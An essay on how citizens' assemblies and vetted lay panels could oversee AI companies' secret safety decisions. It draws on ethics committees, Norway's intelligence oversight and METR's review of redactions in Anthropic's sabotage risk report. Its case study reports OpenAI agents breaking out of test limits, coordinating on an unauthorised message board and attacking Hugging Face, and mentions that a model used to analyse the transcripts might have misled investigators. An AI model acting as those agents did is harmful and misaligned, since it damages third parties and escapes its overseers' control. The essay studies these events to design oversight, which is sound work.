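Critics of advisory assemblies think governments gain too much from them. They argue that a minister can publicly welcome an assembly's report and adopt only what she had already planned, and that the public will find it harder to object because citizens took part. The French experience and the Spanish findings give this argument some support. AI research has a similar problem. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) cites a review of 80 academic articles in which most projects involved outsiders without letting them influence the core objectives.

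Governments gain little from an assembly that changes nothing, because many people already doubt that they can influence decisions. The OECD found that only 32% of people in its member countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* cites a survey in which 60% of British adults didn't feel they had meaningful input into government decisions about AI. Ignoring an assembly's report can also embarrass the government later, because opposition politicians and campaigners can quote it.

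Making recommendations binding, the obvious remedy, would make the members' lack of a mandate a serious problem. In Snohomish, 24 votes would have been enough to make a rule for more than 870,000 people. The facilitators also limited discussion to the county's own use of AI, so members who cared about the environmental effects of data centres had to write their proposals in their own time, for an appendix. If the result had been binding, interested parties, including well-funded companies, would have had a strong reason to fight for control over the topic.

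As a middle option, a legislature could promise to hold a recorded vote on each recommendation, in the assembly's own wording, within a fixed time. Elected members would keep the final say, so the mandate argument wouldn't apply, but they could no longer drop a proposal without a recorded vote or pass a weakened version in the assembly's name. If the wording had a legal flaw, they could send it back to the assembly once for correction. They could still pass a different version afterwards, but everyone could see who had changed it.

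For an AI regulator, the equivalent would be to publish a decision on every recommendation, with reasons that a court or parliamentary committee could examine. The regulator could reject a proposed risk threshold as unworkable, but it would have to explain why and say which threshold it would apply instead. Much of the evidence for this might be secret, in which case the assembly's members would need someone they trusted to check it.

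## Can lay members oversee work that is secret and fast?

An assembly that reviewed an AI company's safety decisions would need to know what the company knew. Much of this is in risk reports that also contain trade secrets, or details that could help someone misuse a model. If the company publishes the reports in full, rivals and attackers can read them, but if it removes the sensitive passages, members can't tell whether it has also removed something embarrassing.

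Speed is a separate problem. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, more than 50 of OpenAI's agents joined an unauthorised message board within hours of the first message, and about 700 were taking part in the attack three days later, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). By comparison, the findings of the Swiss assembly on AI, which met in November 2025, came out three months later in EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (February 2026).

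### Which tasks suit an assembly?

An August 2026 essay, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, separates four tasks that people often group together:

1. Stating values, including how much risk society should accept.
2. Diagnosing a technical incident.
3. Choosing an emergency response.
4. Reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately.

The essay recommends using assemblies to state values and review conduct. Specialists would handle diagnosis, because it is urgent, needs expert knowledge and may involve hazardous information. In emergencies, officials would act quickly within limits that an assembly had set in advance.

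The Hugging Face investigation supports leaving diagnosis to specialists. The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators missed for some time. Adding lay members to the team would have helped little.

The timeline in OpenAI's technical report suggests that limits set in advance might have helped. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to agents misusing an internal system during a security test. The on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, staff took the system offline and fixed some weaknesses. They resumed testing on 7 July, and the activity that led to the attack began the next day.

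Suppose an assembly had decided a year earlier that companies must stop any test in which agents break out of their assigned limits, and that someone outside the testing team must approve a restart. Staff would then have had to stop the test on 27 June, without an assembly having to meet that day.

Such a rule could interrupt a lot of useful work. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An assembly could decide how many false alarms to accept if somebody told it how often they happen. The rule would also fail if nobody recognised the danger. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't see the significance of the agents' communications in early July.

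The essay's evidence on stating values is weaker. Its example is the French climate convention, but the government had already set the emissions target, which is the nearest equivalent to a risk threshold for AI. So the convention is better evidence that citizens can find a fair way to meet a limit than that they can set one.

Reviewing conduct is also harder than the essay suggests. Anyone judging the decision of 27 June would have to find out what staff had seen and why they thought it was safe to continue. Reviewers have more time than emergency responders, but they may need access to the same secret information.

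### Outsiders who already see sensitive material

Norway lets outsiders inspect its intelligence services. Parliament elects the seven members of the EOS Committee and wants them to have varied backgrounds, both in and outside politics. They serve terms of up to four years, renewable once, and can't be sitting members of parliament or have worked for the services, according to the EOS Committee's *Annual Report 2023* (2024). All have top-level security clearance and a duty of secrecy.

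The EOS Committee may demand access to archives, registers and premises. It lists one exception, which parliament approved, for "particularly sensitive information" held by the foreign intelligence service. The committee can't give the services orders or review how effective they are, but it can criticise them in public. Its *Annual report for 2025* (2026) has a section on the police security service's failure to review the personal data it had registered.

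Secrecy can still prevent the committee from explaining what it has found. The broadcaster NRK revealed that the intelligence service had for years stored data on Norwegians' electronic communications in and out of the country. A commentator quoted by News in English complained that until then the public had received only "cryptic hints" from the committee's 2016 report.

Lay members have more formal power on research ethics committees, where they vote on whether a study can go ahead. To do this, they read unpublished research plans, some of which are commercially sensitive. The UK has over 900 committee members, of whom more than 280 are lay members, according to the Health Research Authority's *People like you review health and social care research studies*. American boards must include at least one person who isn't a scientist and at least one with no other tie to the institution.

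A vote doesn't guarantee lay members influence. *Medical Dominance within Research Ethics Committees*, based on interviews with ten lay and ten expert members in the UK, found that the medical profession strongly influenced the committees. Research described by Georgia Tech casts doubt on whether non-experts on American review boards choose to participate equally. One specialist quoted in Relias Media's *Nurses can add ethical focus to IRB deliberations* calls adding outside members "a waste of time" because they defer to physicians, though this is only his opinion.

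Evidence from real meetings is more mixed. *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (2012) drew on recordings of 17 meetings and interviews with 15 community members. These members seldom led the review of an application. They took a larger part in discussing applications assigned to others, where they concentrated on what the consent forms told participants. This fits the essay's division of tasks, since judging whether people have been properly informed takes less scientific knowledge than judging whether a drug is safe. Training might also reduce deference, and lay members surveyed for Relias Media's *IRBs’ lay members want more education, respect* asked for more training.

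Oakland, California, gives outsiders a say before the police adopt a surveillance technology. Its Privacy Advisory Commission has nine volunteers, including privacy advocates, technologists and lawyers, according to the Policing Project's *Oakland Prioritizes Front-End Accountability on Privacy and Surveillance*. A city agency must explain to the commission in writing how it would use the technology. The commission advises the city council, which makes the decision.

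The city's law also limits secrecy by protecting whistleblowers and barring the city from signing non-disclosure agreements, according to the City of Oakland's *PAC Surveillance Technology Ordinance Approved by City Council* (2018). Under rules published by the City of Oakland (2021), yearly reports describe in general terms the objects that equipment was installed on, without revealing its exact location. An AI company could similarly disclose that a safeguard had failed without explaining how to defeat it.

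Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission influences routine work. According to April 2026 minutes in its *June 4 PAC Agenda Packet* (2026), police agreed to add information to a report on a tool that monitors communications but not their content. The commission has less power when the police resist. The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021) reports that one of its members, Brian Hofer, asked a court that year to make the police delete old licence-plate data. Government Technology quotes Hofer as saying that ordinary people can describe a bad encounter with the police but don't know how to write the safeguards. The commission's bylaws therefore require members with relevant backgrounds, so it is better evidence that informed outsiders can oversee this work than that people chosen by lot can.

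American courts choose grand jurors by a method closer to a lottery. These ordinary citizens hear secret evidence and decide whether to approve criminal charges. Grand juries show that people chosen at random can keep secrets, but they nearly always approve the charges that prosecutors propose, probably because they hear only the prosecutor's case.

### A panel that sees everything and an assembly that sees a summary

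A public body could combine these arrangements by giving a few people full access and asking a larger group to make the value judgements. It might work like this:

1. A panel has nine members who pass security vetting: four specialists and five lay members, drawn by lot from people who have served on an earlier assembly. None may have financial ties to an AI company.
2. The company gives the panel its unredacted report and a reason for every passage it wants to withhold.
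3. The panel checks whether each reason is true and whether the passage would matter to the assembly's decision. A judge settles disputes.
4. The panel certifies a summary, and members who disagree can attach their objections.
5. An assembly of about 100 people reads the summary, questions the panel and the company, and publishes its judgement.

METR has already done much of the panel's work on redactions. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the unredacted version of a report on the risk that the model Claude Opus 4.6 might act against its developer. Anthropic had redacted five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether each redaction balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of the redactions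 affected METR's disagreements with the report.

METR concluded that publishing the redacted passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without much improving the public's understanding. It also found that one passage labelled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have published part of another. METR (2025) had also found the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report justified on balance. Five redactions are few enough for lay members to discuss one by one, and the same procedure could apply to the redacted accounts that auditors send legislators under California's SB 813.

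In METR's review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR didn't assess whether each answer should have been in the report. A company could leave awkward facts out of its report and so never have to redact them. The panel should therefore be able to add missing information to the summary as well as check the company's redactions.

Certifying a summary is a serious responsibility. The British government has an advisory panel on its own use of AI, with members from civil society. In *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, its chair, Tennison (2026), says the panel can't provide assurance that public bodies are acting responsibly, lacks deep expertise on some topics, and can't represent every affected community. To provide that assurance, a panel would need paid staff and a legal right to documents.

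Lay members might also defer to the four specialists, as some do on ethics committees. Giving lay members their own adviser and letting them speak first would help. They could also vote separately on whether the summary tells an ordinary reader enough to judge the company, since they know at least as much about that as the specialists do.

Vetting would make the panel less representative, since people with family or other ties abroad may find it harder to get clearance. The assembly wouldn't need vetting because it would see no secrets, so it could still resemble the population.

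### What each group would have learned about the Hugging Face attack

The table applies this design to the events of 2026, assuming that OpenAI had to tell the panel about serious internal alerts within a day.

| Date | What happened | Vetted panel | Assembly and public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's staff investigate an alert and let the test continue | Learns of the alert and the decision | Learn nothing |
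| 5–7 July | Staff take a compromised system offline, then resume tests | Can ask why testing resumed | Learn nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Learns nothing, because OpenAI doesn't know | Learn nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Can ask whether it is connected to the earlier alerts | Learn that an attack took place |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its agents, then discloses this | Learns a day before the public | Learn the basic facts |
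| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish reports | Has both reports without redactions | Can read the public reports and a certified summary |

How much earlier than the public the panel learns of an incident depends almost entirely on what companies must report. If OpenAI had to report only confirmed harm to others, the panel would have heard on 20 July, one day before everybody else. A duty to report alerts would have given it two weeks' warning before the attack. The panel might still have done nothing, since OpenAI's own responders thought the test could continue. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes. However, an alert about a test may not count as a serious incident.

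Once OpenAI had identified its agents, the panel could have followed the investigation as it developed. METR's investigators first arrived on 29 July and returned twice in August, revising their findings each time. METR thinks that a full investigation can take weeks or months, but that a narrower one can provide basic facts sooner. The panel could have certified a one-page account in early August, and the assembly could have met in September with the full summary.

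The panel would also have seen more than the public did. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim extracts in the public version. OpenAI withheld some context about how it had trained the main model involved, citing intellectual property. METR marked such gaps in the text and stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. This is close to giving a reason for every redaction, although the terms let OpenAI remove any non-public information.

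METR didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication, so it provided no comparable check on it. According to OpenAI (2026), outside advisers took part in the company's review, which its Safety and Security Committee oversaw. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the report omits the exact prompt the agents received. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes the report for including essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models or from OpenAI's employees.

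The employees' reasoning matters most for a lay review. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. To judge whether OpenAI was negligent or made an understandable mistake, the assembly would need to know what the on-call staff thought on 27 June and whether they had a rule for stopping tests. The panel could interview the staff and summarise their answers without revealing how the agents got out.

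Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law requiring companies to publish records of what their agents did. This would be simpler than a panel and reduce the public's dependence on one, but unedited records could teach others how to repeat an attack. Few citizens could read 1,300 long transcripts, so most would still need someone to summarise them.

### What the panel could still miss

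The panel would depend on the monitored company for most of its information. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI limited METR to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. These limits excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's response. Commenters on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, objected to the narrow scope, and one called for the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return for more data when the first set proved inadequate.

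METR also admits that wanting to stay on good terms with companies, and not discourage them from inviting investigators, affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. A panel with a legal right of access could choose its own questions and wouldn't need to worry about being invited back.

A right of access to a company's information cannot reveal what the company has overlooked. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic did not consider the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers. It later raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A panel that read the original report without redactions could have certified a summary of it as accurate without knowing that the assessment was incomplete.

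The panel would therefore need sources outside the company. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it, so victims should be able to report directly to the panel. Employees should be able to as well, with legal protection. But some victims won't know they have been attacked, as the Australian Medicare case showed.

The evidence may be unreliable. METR's investigators analysed the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. An assembly would then rely on a panel that relied on investigators who relied on a model made by the company under review. Repeating a sample of the analysis with another developer's model would provide some protection.

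Wider access creates a security risk too. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents involving outside attackers, including the theft of a key for using public AI models in March. It believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive. A panel could let its members read documents only in a secure room, though this would slow its work somewhat.

Finally, the panel might find something alarming that it isn't allowed to describe, so it could give the assembly only vague hints. The law could let the panel tell the assembly that withheld evidence would probably change the assembly's decision, and require the panel to show that evidence to a regulator with the power to act.
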